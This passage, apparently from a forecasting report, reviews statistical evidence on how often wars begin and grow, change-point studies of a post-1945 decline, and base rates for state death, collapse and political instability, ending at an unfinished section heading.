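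Cirillo and Taleb report a value of about 1.5 for an exponent they call ξ. It looks similar to Clauset's α but measures something different, and a higher ξ means a fatter tail. A ξ of 1.5 corresponds to an α of about 1.67, at which about 22 per cent of large conflicts would grow tenfold, compared with 30 per cent at Clauset's value. Both α values are below 2, so the average does not settle in either case. This result also held up when Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of missing records by randomly removing up to a tenth of the large conflicts, 100,000 times over. In more than 99 per cent of the samples, ξ stayed above 1, which is equivalent to α below 2.

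Even if the rate of conflict is constant worldwide, it can vary over time for a given pair of countries. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, measured 2,369 gaps between successive conflicts within the same pair of states from 1816 to 2014, counting threats and shows of force as well as wars. Gaps of about 250 days to 55 years followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.3. An exponential curve, which a constant rate would produce, fitted much worse.

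Under that power law, the chance of renewed conflict is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the last one. Two countries that clashed a year ago are about ten times as likely to clash in the next month as two that last clashed ten years ago. This is consistent with Richardson, because adding up many irregular and largely separate series tends to produce a total that looks random. The power law also means that a forecast about one rivalry, such as that between the United States and China, should give more weight to the pair's recent history than a global rate would.

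### Braumoeller's rate of disputes

Wars are rare, so the political scientist Bear Braumoeller studied uses of military force by one state against another, which are more common and could grow into wars. The larger number of cases makes a change easier to detect. He divided the number of incidents by the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight each other. This excludes pairs such as Paraguay and Myanmar but includes almost every pair with a great power, which can reach almost any other state.

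Braumoeller's first results, reported in *Is War Really Disappearing?* (2013) from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, showed essentially no change in 200 years in how readily countries used force against one another. Braumoeller thought that empires had broken up into smaller, weaker states that lay farther apart, which left countries less able to fight one another but no less willing. Steven Pinker objected that some uses of force carry no risk of war, as when an American warship fires missiles at a country that cannot respond. Braumoeller told the non-profit 80,000 Hours that he accepted the point and afterwards counted only incidents in which the other side also used force.

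The revised measure in his 2019 book *Only the Dead* was no longer flat over time. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, leaving aside jumps during the world wars, and then fell by more than half. By this measure, the decades after 1945 were the most dispute-prone of the period. A forecaster would therefore get a lower base rate of disputes by starting the baseline in either 1816 or 1991 instead of 1945.

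Braumoeller regards the fall in conflict after the Cold War as real and very large, and links it to changes in international order, the rules and alliances that groups of states build. But his data end no later than 2015, and Uppsala counted a record number of conflicts between states in 2025, so the fall may not have lasted.

He also added up wars between states, wars between states and outside groups, and wars between non-state groups. He couldn't turn this total into a rate, since nobody has a list of all the groups that could have fought. The total showed no change at any date in 200 years. This matters for the risk of a small war growing into a world war, because the number of chances for escalation depends on the number of wars, not on the rate per pair.

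In a review of Braumoeller's book, Spagat writes that Braumoeller mostly attacks the claim that war has declined steadily for centuries, while Pinker describes a jagged decline that came mostly after 1945 and could reverse. A test for a steady trend since 1815 is a weak test of Pinker's view. Braumoeller gives other reasons he could be wrong. The statistician Nils Hjort thinks he chose the wrong tests, and the Correlates of War data leave out many non-European states. Adding those states would add wars, but it would also add pairs of states that could have fought and did not, so the effect on the early rate of war is unclear.

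The dispute between Braumoeller and Pinker over great-power war shows how much the estimated chance of a long peace depends on which wars are counted. Both used Levy's list of great-power wars since 1495. Pinker calculated that, at the pre-1945 rate of wars between great powers, a 65-year period with only the Korean War had a one-in-a-thousand chance. Braumoeller put the chance of seven decades of peace at 24.3 per cent. He told 80,000 Hours that he had counted only systemic wars, which draw in most of the great powers, and that these came about once every 50 years. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of 70 years without such a war is 0.98^70, which matches his figure, and the chance falls below 5 per cent only after about 150 years.

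Both calculations can be right because great powers used to fight each other much more often than they fought world wars. Wars between great powers were frequent enough that their near absence since 1945 is strong evidence of a change from the average of the previous 450 years. World wars were always too rare for their absence to prove much. A forecast of a limited clash between American and Chinese forces therefore relies on different evidence from a forecast of a third world war, even if both start from the same list of wars.

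### How wars grow

Counts of how often wars begin don't show how large they grow. Braumoeller compared the sizes of wars before and after each possible date of change since 1815, and found that the chance of a war growing by a given factor was much the same throughout. On that basis, the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports that if states keep fighting 50 wars per century, the chance of a war in the next hundred years with battle deaths above 1 per cent of the world's population, or at least 70 million people, is about 13 per cent.

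To find the reason, Clauset and colleagues examined how individual wars develop. A war can become large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time or escalates. To measure escalation, they took PRIO's yearly estimates of battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and divided each year's deaths by those of the year before. In 44 per cent of cases the ratio was exactly 1, meaning no change, probably in part because the compilers of the data often spread a war's total evenly over several years.

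When a war continued for another year, its yearly deaths were about equally likely to rise or fall, and the changes were sometimes huge. Each further year carried roughly a 10 per cent risk that yearly deaths would double and a 1 per cent risk that they would grow tenfold or more. Civil wars that killed more than about 500 people a year tended to become less deadly the next year, perhaps because rebels run short of recruits and money. Large interstate wars were as likely to keep growing as to shrink, because governments can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies.

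To test whether escalation explains the final sizes of civil wars, Clauset and colleagues simulated wars by drawing a duration, a first-year death toll and a series of yearly escalation ratios from the real records. The simulated sizes closely matched the real distribution. When they left the ratios out, so that each war continued at its starting intensity, the simulation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

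Only 18 wars between states in the data lasted more than a year, and they yielded just 97 ratios, so the researchers used the ratios from civil wars. They also multiplied the first-year deaths by 20 and let the intensity change twice a year. With those settings, the simulation reproduced the sizes of the 95 interstate wars since 1823, including the largest. Escalation of this kind is therefore enough to generate Richardson's power law, although other settings also fitted and the real wars may have grown differently.

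The ratios come entirely from the postwar period, yet they reproduce the sizes of wars from the nineteenth century onwards, which is some evidence that wars since 1945 can still grow as large as earlier ones. If so, halving the number of wars would only halve the risk of a very large one, and each new interstate war would still carry a small chance of catastrophe. None of the wars in the data had great powers with large nuclear arsenals on opposite sides, so the study offers no evidence on whether nuclear weapons would stop such a war from escalating or make it far worse.

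Escalation also makes forecasts for single countries very uncertain. Clauset and colleagues simulated civil wars starting in 2025 or 2060 in China, India, the United States and Nigeria. The most common outcome was about 50,000 battle deaths in China and India and about 10,000 in the United States and Nigeria, but most results fell between 1,000 and a million. Even if a forecaster knew exactly when AI would trigger a civil war, the number of deaths would still be very hard to predict.

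### What a non-significant result means

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed. When the data are not surprising enough, the test fails to reject the assumption of no change, but that assumption may still be false. When events are rare, a test will often miss a real change.

Suppose large wars began once every 7.5 years on average until 1940, when the true rate halved. Over the next 64 years, the old rate would produce an average of 8.5 large wars and the new rate 4.3. To reject the old rate at the 5 per cent level, a researcher would have to see three or fewer. At the halved rate, that happens only about 38 per cent of the time, so the researcher would miss the change more often than not.

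The actual count of five large wars is compatible, by the usual 95 per cent standard, with a true rate anywhere from one every 5.5 years to one every 39 years. The rate before 1940 was one every 6.2 years, so the risk may not have fallen at all, or it may have fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. The best single estimate is that it halved. Clauset similarly concludes that the rules governing war may have changed, but not dramatically, and acknowledges that having only 95 wars weakens any test.

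In 2015 Cirillo and Taleb wrote that "present data are not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence", but the same paper goes beyond that conclusion by describing humanity as being as violent as usual over the last 500 years. Cirillo goes further in *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, and writes that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. That is too strong. There were five large wars when the earlier rate would have produced about ten, which is weak evidence of a decline but should still move a forecast a little.

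The result also depends on the researcher's starting assumption. A researcher who started by assuming that nuclear weapons and the postwar order had halved the risk of large wars could not reject that assumption using the same five wars either. Statisticians usually treat "no change" as the default because it is simple, but forecasters don't have to. The tests are compatible with both views, so a forecaster with good independent reasons to think that the world changed in 1945 can keep that belief.

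The tests have almost no power for the largest wars. Suppose that wars as deadly as the Second World War used to happen once every 161 years on average, as in Clauset's model, and became impossible in 1945. About 480 years would have to pass without such a war before the absence became significant at the 5 per cent level. Clauset told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who fought, where and why, might shorten the wait for evidence about large wars in general.

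## Tests that look for a date when war changed

Clauset's simulations showed that the postwar record could have occurred even if the risk of war had stayed constant. They could not show which date would best fit the record if the risk did change. Statisticians call such a date a change point. A forecaster who trusted an estimated change point would start the baseline there, whether or not it fell in 1945.

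### How the search works

To look for a change point, researchers list wars in the order they began and pick a candidate date. They fit one distribution to the wars before that date and another to the wars after it, then measure how much better the two describe the data than a single distribution does. They repeat this for every possible date and choose the one with the largest improvement.

Two distributions always fit at least as well as one, because they have more numbers to adjust, and with enough splits a researcher could match any series perfectly. Each extra split therefore carries a penalty. Fagan and colleagues write the task as choosing the number of change points, m, and their dates so as to minimise

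C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₘ₊₁ + f(m)

Each C measures how badly a distribution fits its own stretch of wars, and the penalty f(m) grows with the number of splits.

Very large wars make the usual tests for a change date unreliable, because these tests compare averages or variances and one world war can dominate both. Fagan and colleagues tried the standard methods on artificial power-law data that contained a single change. Most methods gave the wrong number of changes, and one gave at least 50 every time.

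Using logarithms reduces the problem. If the sizes of wars above some minimum follow a power law with exponent α, the average of ln(size ÷ minimum) equals 1 ÷ (α − 1), so two exponents can be compared by comparing two averages of logarithms. On that scale, the Second World War's value is only about four times the average for the 51 large wars to which Clauset fitted a power law.

### Interstate wars: 1965 or 1950

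In January 2018 the statistician Nils Lid Hjort published a search of this kind on the University of Oslo website, using the same 51 wars. The best split fell on 7 February 1965, the date of the attack on Camp Holloway, an American base in South Vietnam. The average logarithm was 2.219 for the 37 wars before that date and 1.077 for the 14 after it, which gives exponents of 1.45 and 1.93. About 35 per cent of large wars go on to grow tenfold with the first exponent, compared with about 12 per cent with the second.

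Whether that split is worth keeping depends on the penalty for making the model more complex. The split improves the fit by about 4.7 points, calculated from Hjort's averages as twice the gain in log-likelihood. It also adds two parameters, a second exponent and a date. Under the commonly used Akaike criterion, the penalty is two points per parameter, or 4 in all, so the split just passes. Under the stricter Bayesian information criterion, the penalty per parameter is the logarithm of the number of wars, or 7.9 for both, so the split fails.

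Hjort reported a p-value of 0.007 for the difference between the two groups. That figure overstates the evidence, because the calculation assumes 1965 was fixed in advance, but Hjort chose the year that gave the clearest difference. A general test for any change over time did not reject the hypothesis of no change, and a version tuned to this kind of change gave a p-value of 0.06. Céline Cunen, who ran the search, also warned that the date was not "bomb-proof", as Røsjø (2018) reports in *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*.

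Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled all 95 interstate wars rather than only the largest 51. Their formula approaches a power law for very large wars but also covers small ones, so they could detect a change in wars of any size. They concluded that the distribution of war sizes had changed, most likely in 1950. After that, the median war killed fewer people and the distribution had a thinner tail.

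The date is uncertain. Cunen, Hermansen and Hjort had developed a way to attach a confidence level to every possible date, in *Confidence distributions for change-points and regime shifts*. For the war data, 1939 and 1965 are also strong candidates, so a forecaster cannot be sure whether the Korean War belongs to the old pattern or the new one. The Oslo statisticians got a clearer result when, according to Røsjø, they looked for a change of style in a fifteenth-century Catalan novel whose author died before finishing it. They found one at about chapter 371 of 487, and historians already knew that a second writer had completed the book. For war there are only 95 data points and no comparable outside evidence of when a change took place.

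Hjort split the 95 wars at 1945 and put the median at about 11,800 deaths before and 5,300 after, a drop of 55 per cent. Even if the drop is real, Fazal's argument about military medicine offers another explanation. If the number of wounded for each soldier killed rises from three to nine, the same number of casualties includes 60 per cent fewer deaths. Medicine could account for much of the drop without any war having become less intense, although not every army has had access to modern care.

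### Adding the word "anti-war"

Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, tried to narrow the range of dates with a second kind of evidence. The paper takes up a suggestion by Steven Pinker. If wars became less deadly because people came to see war as unacceptable, the change in attitudes should also show in what they wrote. Cunen and Hjort collected the yearly frequency of "anti-war" in Google's digitised books and searched it for a change point.

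The word hardly appears before 1914, so they used only the years after that. The word series alone gave 1962 as the best date, with 1927 and 1971 also plausible. They then added the log-likelihoods from battle deaths and from the word, and looked for the date that best fitted both. That date was 1965, whether they weighted the sources equally or gave the word a fifth of the weight. It was not the best date for either source alone, but it had a high likelihood in both.

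The calculation works only if battle deaths and use of the word "anti-war" changed at the same moment for the same reason, which Cunen and Hjort call a strong assumption. Protests against the Vietnam War, for example, would have made the word more common in the mid-1960s even if later wars had been just as deadly as earlier ones. The equal-weight version also looks more precise than the one that gives the word a fifth of the weight, and Cunen and Hjort warn that this apparent precision may mislead anyone who does not fully trust the word data.

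### Wars of every kind

The Oslo studies leave out civil and colonial wars. Fagan and colleagues included them, using all four Correlates of War lists and, separately, Kristian Gleditsch's revised list of interstate and civil wars. They allowed any number of change points and chose no date in advance. They compared the observed distributions directly rather than fitting a formula, with extra attention to the largest wars.

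The study ran each search with two penalty rules, mBIC and CROPS, because they have different weaknesses. On artificial data with no change, mBIC found at least one change in about 45 per cent of trials, and CROPS found three or more in about 64 per cent. When a change did exist, CROPS usually located it better. The study therefore accepted a date only when both rules picked it.

In the Correlates of War data, both rules gave a date just before the First World War and another just after the Second. Gleditsch's list gave candidates in 1912, 1936, 1946 and 1994, but the rules did not agree on any of them until the researchers divided deaths by world population. Then 1994 stood out, and there were signs of a change around 1840. Across all their analyses, the evidence for a change was strong in the 1990s, weaker in the 1830s, and spread over dates between 1910 and 1950. Wars between non-state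 groups showed no change, which suggests the method does not find change points in every dataset.

These dates are approximate. In simulated tests, even the best method put only about a third of its change points within roughly three years of the true one, so the difference between 1946 and 1950 means little. The tests compare the sizes of successive wars and don't measure how often wars begin.

Fagan and colleagues describe the period between the two dates around the world wars, 1910 to 1950, as a "great violence". On this reading, those four decades are the exception and the Long Peace that followed is less remarkable. A forecaster who accepts this would not average the violent decades with the rest of the record into a single base rate. They would instead estimate how likely AI is to start another such period, with only one example since 1816 to work from.

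The change in the 1990s would move the baseline again, to the end of the Cold War. On their university's website, the University of York researchers suggest that United Nations peacekeeping and closer cooperation between countries may explain the change. Their data end well before Uppsala's record count of conflicts in 2025, so a forecaster should not assume that the calmer pattern still holds.

Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, applied a simpler method to the same list of 570 wars from 1816 to 2007. For each year from 1859 to 1970, van Weezel took the share of earlier wars above a given size, updated it with the later wars, and calculated the probability that the share had fallen. Averaged over nine size cut-offs, that probability never rose above 0.37 for raw deaths. One cut-off always contributes zero because every war in the data passes it, but leaving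 it out would raise the peak only to about 0.42.

Dividing deaths by world population reversed the result. The probability of a decline stayed above 0.66 for every candidate date from 1940 and was highest for 1947. Van Weezel took the 0.66 threshold from guidance for the United Nations climate panel, which uses it to mean "likely". For most war sizes, measured by the share of humanity killed, the proportion of wars of that size after 1947 was only about half what the earlier pattern predicted.

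Because world population grew about sevenfold between 1816 and 2007, the two results together suggest that wars did not grow in proportion to population, rather than that they shrank. Van Weezel also measured the proportion of wars that were large. Small wars became more common after 1946, which lowers that proportion even if large wars begin as often as before.

### Fewer conventional wars since 1950

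Spagat and colleagues studied how often wars begin, using Project Mars, a dataset that covers conventional wars whether or not Britain and France recognised both sides. They took 1950 from the earlier studies rather than searching for a date, and tested whether the rate of new wars afterwards could be the same as before.

| Period | Wars begun per year | p-value if the rate had continued after 1950 | Bayesian probability that the rate fell after 1950 |
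|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1899 | 1.50 | below 0.0001 | not given |
| 1900–1950 | 1.04 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| 1800–1950 | 1.34 | below 0.0001 | 0.91 |
| 1951–2011 | 0.80 | – | – |

If wars had kept starting at their 1800 to 1950 rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but the Project Mars dataset lists 49. The chance of 49 or fewer is below one in 10,000 if wars start independently at a constant rate. This is the strongest statistical evidence for any postwar change in war.

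The drop in the rate from the nineteenth century to the postwar period is weaker evidence for a change around 1950, because about two-thirds of it, from 1.50 to 1.04, happened before then. The postwar rate is not significantly lower than the 1900 to 1950 rate at the 5 per cent level. Project Mars counts wars of colonial conquest, and their end may explain part of the early fall. A forecaster who does not expect AI to bring back colonial conquest has little reason to start from the nineteenth-century rate.

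The evidence for a decline also weakens when the test covers only larger wars. Spagat and colleagues repeated the test for every possible minimum size. For wars above the median of 4,178 soldiers killed, they found 28 after 1950, while the earlier rate predicted about 40 (p slightly above 0.03). Once the minimum passed about 4,000 deaths by the low estimates, or 6,000 by the high ones, the decline was no longer significant by their stricter standard. Spagat notes that the actual number of wars was still always below the predicted number.

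That gap shrinks in their counts of the largest wars. Of the wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers, three began before 1900, seven between 1900 and 1950, and four afterwards. The rate was one every 15 years both before and after 1950. The Korean War, which began in 1950 and killed at least 544,000, counts towards the earlier period. Moving it to the later one would give one such war every 17 years before 1950 and one every 12 years from then on. With so few cases, these rates are not evidence of either a rise or a fall.

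Adjusting for population again makes a large difference. When Spagat and colleagues measured deaths per 100,000 people, the fall stayed significant for wars above a threshold of 2.7 to 3.9, which is more than 200,000 deaths at today's population.

If wars above the median size had become 30 per cent less frequent after 1950, the test would have detected the change less than half the time. The researchers also used a Bayesian calculation to estimate the probability of a decline. They began with a range of plausible postwar rates centred on 1.34 wars a year, the rate before 1950, and updated it with the 49 wars that followed. After the update, there was a 99 per cent probability that the postwar rate was below 1.34. When they compared random draws from the original and updated ranges, the updated draw was lower 91 per cent of the time. The 91 per cent figure is smaller because it also includes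 the uncertainty in the original range.

The choice of baseline has opposite effects on this calculation for all wars and for the largest ones. Centring the starting range on 1900 to 1950 lowers the probability of a decline to 79 per cent when all wars count, because fewer wars began in those years than in the nineteenth century. The same choice strengthens the case for a decline in the largest wars, because those years include both world wars. For wars with more than about 30,000 deaths, the results are ambiguous and some versions lean against a decline.

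Spagat and colleagues, in a study that Spagat's university, Royal Holloway, lists as a working paper, cautiously predict that the next few decades will look more like 1951 to 2011 than like 1800 to 1950. The data support this prediction for the number of new conventional wars, but for wars as deadly as the Korean War it relies more on their reading of history.

### Korea as a lesson in limited war

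Spagat and colleagues argue that the Korean War made the superpowers' rivalry more restrained. Before the war, American planners assumed that any war with the Soviet Union would be unrestrained. General Matthew Ridgway recalled that limited warfare "never entered our councils". Some people in Washington also thought the United States could win a nuclear war, and even that it should fight one while it still had far more weapons than the Soviet Union.

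In the Korean War, the North invaded the South with Soviet and Chinese support. American-led forces drove it back and tried to conquer the North, until China intervened. Neither side conquered the other, both suffered enormous losses, and the war came close to going nuclear. Spagat and colleagues conclude that leaders learned from this that overturning the status quo by force was very risky, and also how to fight without escalating to all-out war. Support for coexistence with Moscow and Beijing then spread among American policymakers.

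The Korean War also had effects that could have led to more fighting. Spagat and colleagues rely on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who listed seven features of American policy at the height of the Cold War and found that five appeared only after Korea. These five included high defence budgets, large armies in Europe and anti-communist commitments around the world. Such commitments could draw the United States into local wars, as happened in Vietnam.

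If the Korean War taught the superpowers to limit their wars, the effect should show up mainly in the largest wars, where they might otherwise have fought each other without restraint. In Project Mars, the number of wars fell most clearly among small and medium-sized ones, many of which had no superpower on either side. The Korean War may still have made a superpower war less likely, but that fall is not good evidence that it did.

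### How a change and a constant risk can both fit

Clauset measured something different from Spagat and colleagues. Clauset counted the deadliest quarter of 95 interstate wars and asked whether there had been too few of them since 1945 to be plausible if the risk of war had not changed. Spagat and colleagues counted 252 conventional wars, most of them much smaller, and asked whether fewer began after 1950. Small wars can become rarer while the rate of very large ones stays the same. In the deadliest quarter of their own data, Spagat and colleagues also found no good evidence that wars had become less frequent.

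Clauset and Nygård and colleagues used the same 95 wars but disagree because they modelled different parts of the record. Clauset fitted a power law to the 51 largest wars, while Nygård and colleagues also let the distribution of the 44 smaller ones change. A fall in the typical size of war can therefore show up in their analysis and be nearly invisible in Clauset's. Hjort's earlier search used the same 51 wars as Clauset, and their disagreement is about whether a borderline improvement in fit justifies an extra change point.

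Spagat objects that anyone who believes the distribution of war sizes has not changed must extend a fitted curve far beyond the size of any war since 1945. Several curves fit the data equally well but imply very different chances of an enormous war. The same objection applies to claims that the risk of such a war has fallen, since the tests described here include too few large postwar wars to show it.

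### The missing years since 2011

None of these series includes the wars of the 2020s. The Oslo list ends with a war that began in 2003 because, Cunen told Røsjø, no later conflict had met the definition of an interstate war. Project Mars ends in 2011. Spagat and colleagues came closest to an update by calculating how many new wars between 2012 and 2031 would undo their results.

By their method, about 43 conventional wars would have to begin in those twenty years for the fall in wars of all sizes to stop being significant. That would be more than two a year, well above even the nineteenth-century rate. The 65 conflicts Uppsala recorded in 2025 do not show that this is happening, because most of them had begun earlier or were too small to be included in Project Mars.

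It is less certain whether the slowdown will also become significant for the deadliest quarter of wars. It will do so only if three or fewer of them begin between 2012 and 2031. Five began in the twenty years before 2012, all of them before 1998. In March 2023, Spagat and colleagues thought that the war in Ukraine was almost certainly large enough to count as the first of the new period.

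## Records of state collapse and internal disorder

A state can fall without a conventional war if a neighbour annexes it, it breaks apart, or its government loses control of the country. Moving the baseline from 1945 back to 1816 or earlier does not move all forecasts of these events in the same direction. Hardly any state has disappeared through conquest since 1945, while civil wars and failed governments have been common. A count that starts in 1945 can therefore make conquest look almost impossible and still give a reasonable rate for civil war.

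### States that disappeared

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) was the first systematic count in international relations of how often states disappear. By Fazal's definition, a state dies when it formally loses control over its foreign policy to another state. According to Knowt's study notes on the article, 50 of the 202 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2003 died, most of them by violence, and the violent deaths stopped after 1945. "Stopped" is slightly too strong, since North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq also annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months.

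The share of a quarter understates the risk that states used to face, because many of the 202 states became independent only after 1945 and were at risk for less time. Fazal's later book, *State Death*, starts from a map of the world in 1816, and half the countries on it no longer exist. If all those losses came by 1945, each country's risk of disappearing was about 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate, about one of today's 193 United Nations members would disappear every year, whereas the postwar record suggests a rate close to zero. The older rate is surely too high for today, since several of the lost countries were small German and Italian states that merged into Germany and Italy.

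Fazal argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are the most vulnerable to annexation. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Geography cannot explain the drop in annexations after 1945, because rivals still had states between them. Fazal attributes the drop to a change in norms, as governments came to treat the seizure of a whole country as illegitimate. If Fazal is right, the postwar rate is the better guide to future annexations while the norm holds, but a poor one if it fails.

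The number of state deaths also depends on the definition. Lemke's *How States Die* redefines both the state and its death, and counts Somalia as having died in 1991 and Iraq in 2003. Somalia's central government collapsed and criminal groups found a safe haven there, but no other country annexed it. Someone who fears that AI will make governments lose control of their countries needs a count like Lemke's, which includes postwar cases.

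The changes that made conquest rare may also have encouraged secession. In *Membership Has Its Privileges*, Fazal and Griffiths (2014) used data on secessionist movements from 1816 to 2011 and found that secessionism became significantly more common after 1945. They argue that security, economic and normative changes in the international system made independence more attractive. A region that need not fear conquest has less reason to remain part of a larger state. A baseline that starts in 1816 therefore gives a lower rate of secessionism than one that starts in 1945.

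### Whether states weaken with age

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) asked whether states become more likely to end as they age. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), their main sample was 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. They repeated the analysis on 291 polities from Seshat, a databank of past societies.

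Scheffer and colleagues used survival analysis, a method from the study of deaths in people and failures in machines. If a state's risk of ending were the same every year, λ, the share of states reaching age t would be exp(−λt), and more states would end in their first century than in any later one. Fewer states in the data ended early than this predicts, and the most common lifespan is around 200 years. In the curve that fit best, the yearly risk climbs steeply for about two centuries and then stays level. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), a person's risk of dying instead doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100. Because the risk for states levels off, some lasted for millennia.

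Resilience estimates that states last about 200 years on average, which implies an average risk of ending of about 0.5 per cent a year, or 5 per cent a decade. Old states, whose risk has levelled off, must face somewhat more than that, since young ones face less. On this evidence, a forecaster would give a state founded 50 years ago a lower base rate than one founded 250 years ago, but would have no reason to give different base rates to states founded 250 and 500 years ago.

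Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes an earlier analysis of 42 ancient empires by Samuel Arbesman, in which an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The larger samples suggest that the risk rises with age, but Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, shows that missing records could produce the same pattern. A state that lasted ten years may have left no ruins and no mention in its neighbours' chronicles. Researchers mostly sampled Seshat at intervals of 100 years, so a state that existed only between two sampling dates could be left out.

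Wand supposed that every state faces the same constant risk λₛ, and that the chance of a state entering the database rises with its age t as 1 − exp(−λₚt). Multiplying the two gives the pattern of lifespans that a historian would see:

exp(−λₛt) × (1 − exp(−λₚt)) = exp(−λₛt) − exp(−(λₛ + λₚ)t)

This curve starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls, as the real data do. It fits the main sample almost as well as the aging curve does, with a difference of 1.1 points on the Akaike criterion, and the gap is a little larger for Seshat. Wand does not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, who acknowledged that their selection was biased against poorly documented areas.

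If Wand's version is right, a state's age doesn't help predict its collapse, and estimates based on recorded lifespans understate the risk. Under the formula, the average recorded lifespan is 1/λₛ + 1/(λₛ + λₚ), while the true average is 1/λₛ. The true average is therefore between half the recorded average and the full recorded average. If the recorded average is 200 years, the true average is between 100 and 200 years, and the yearly risk is between 0.5 and 1 per cent.

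A bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the rate today is that the main dataset counts some orderly changes of ruler as the end of a state and omits some of the most famous collapses. Kemp, who built the dataset, notes that an "end" may mean the collapse of all institutions, a coup that brought in a new Chinese dynasty, or Rome's change from republic to empire. The dataset leaves out 30 polities, including the Maya and the Indus Valley civilisation, because their dates were too uncertain or they may not have been states.

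Conquest probably ended many of these states. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a simulation of premodern states, about 30 per cent of them fell to internal crises and growing neighbours annexed the rest. If real states fell in similar proportions, the risk of internal collapse was closer to 0.15 per cent a year than 0.5 per cent, and the rest was the risk of conquest, which has nearly vanished since 1945. The lower figure may not apply to great powers. All of the largest empires in the simulation fell to internal crises, because few rivals were strong enough to invade them.

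Modern states may also age differently from premodern ones. *Cliophysics*, a study of African polities, found that in many countries the risk of a change of polity is high at first, settles, and rises again later. More than 70 per cent of the countries with that pattern had serious or extreme scores on an index of state fragility. In the premodern data, by contrast, states were safest when young, perhaps because those that failed early left no record. Scheffer told the University of Exeter that modern societies differ from premodern ones but that the mechanisms that destabilised earlier states still matter. This is a reasonable warning, but it does not give a rate of collapse for modern states.

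### A forecasting model built on postwar data

The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force tried to forecast which countries would become unstable within two years. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents its best-known model. The data cover every country with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003. Instability includes civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, genocides, the collapse of central authority, and sudden shifts away from democracy. A shift away from democracy counts only if the country loses at least six points on a 21-point scale within three years, so the data may leave out the slow erosion that worries many experts on democratic backsliding.

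Goldstone and colleagues found 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), a rate of 1.9 per cent. The rate depends on which postwar year the count starts from. If every country faced a 1.9 per cent risk each year, each would have about a 17 per cent chance of an episode within ten years.

| Period | New episodes | Episodes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1964 | 35 | 3.5 |
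| 1965–1974 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 1975–1984 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 1985–1994 | 28 | 2.8 |
| 1995–2003 | 17 | 1.9 |

A forecaster whose baseline starts in 1995 would expect about a third fewer episodes a year than one whose baseline starts in 1955. The drop is larger per country because the number of independent states grew.

The researchers built the model using a design borrowed from medicine. They matched each of 117 onsets for which they had good data with three countries in the same region that stayed stable at that time, then looked for conditions that had differed two years before the onset. After testing dozens of variables, they kept four: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state-led discrimination against a minority.

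Regime type mattered most. The riskiest type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where elections are competitive but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Its odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy, although the data are compatible with 14 to 101 times. Full democracies were not significantly riskier than full autocracies. A country around the 75th percentile for infant mortality had nearly seven times the odds of instability of one around the 25th.

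The model correctly classified just over 80 per cent of both the onsets and the stable cases. Goldstone and colleagues then estimated it on data up to 1994, updated it each year, and ranked countries by risk for 1995 to 2004. The fifth of country-years with the highest scores contained 18 of the 21 onsets, but also 233 country-years without one. Onsets therefore occurred in only about 7 per cent of the high-risk country-years, compared with 0.3 per cent of the rest. The ranking is still useful, but the model's 80 per cent accuracy does not mean that a country it flags has an 80 per cent chance of instability.

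The test was also easier than a real forecast because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data from the whole period to 2003, although they held back the later data when they calculated each variable's weight. Of the four onsets they added to the data afterwards, the model placed three in the riskiest fifth.

Because Goldstone and colleagues compared each unstable country with stable ones from the same years, their model can show that one country was riskier than another in 1970, but not whether 1970 was a riskier year than 1930. They converted the model's scores into probabilities by scaling them to the frequency of onsets between 1955 and 2003, so the probabilities reflect a postwar baseline. That baseline leaves out the revolutions that followed the First World War and the failure of many European democracies in the 1930s. The data also contain no year in which the great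 powers were fighting one another in a general war. If AI helped to cause such a war, the model would have no example of how one affects governments.

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) retested the model and found that its predictive power varied widely over time. It was highest from 1995 to 2004, the period that the original researchers had used for their test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which struck autocracies that the model had rated as low-risk, explain only part of the decline. The paper found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

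A relationship estimated on the 1980s and 1990s had already weakened by the 2010s, which is evidence that the process was not stationary even within the postwar period. Starting the baseline in 1955 instead of 1816 therefore does not solve the problem. A model's detail also becomes less useful as the forecast extends further ahead. Goldstone and colleagues found that accuracy fell only to 75 per cent at a four-year lead, but they tested the model on the same era in which they built it.

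### A database of past crises

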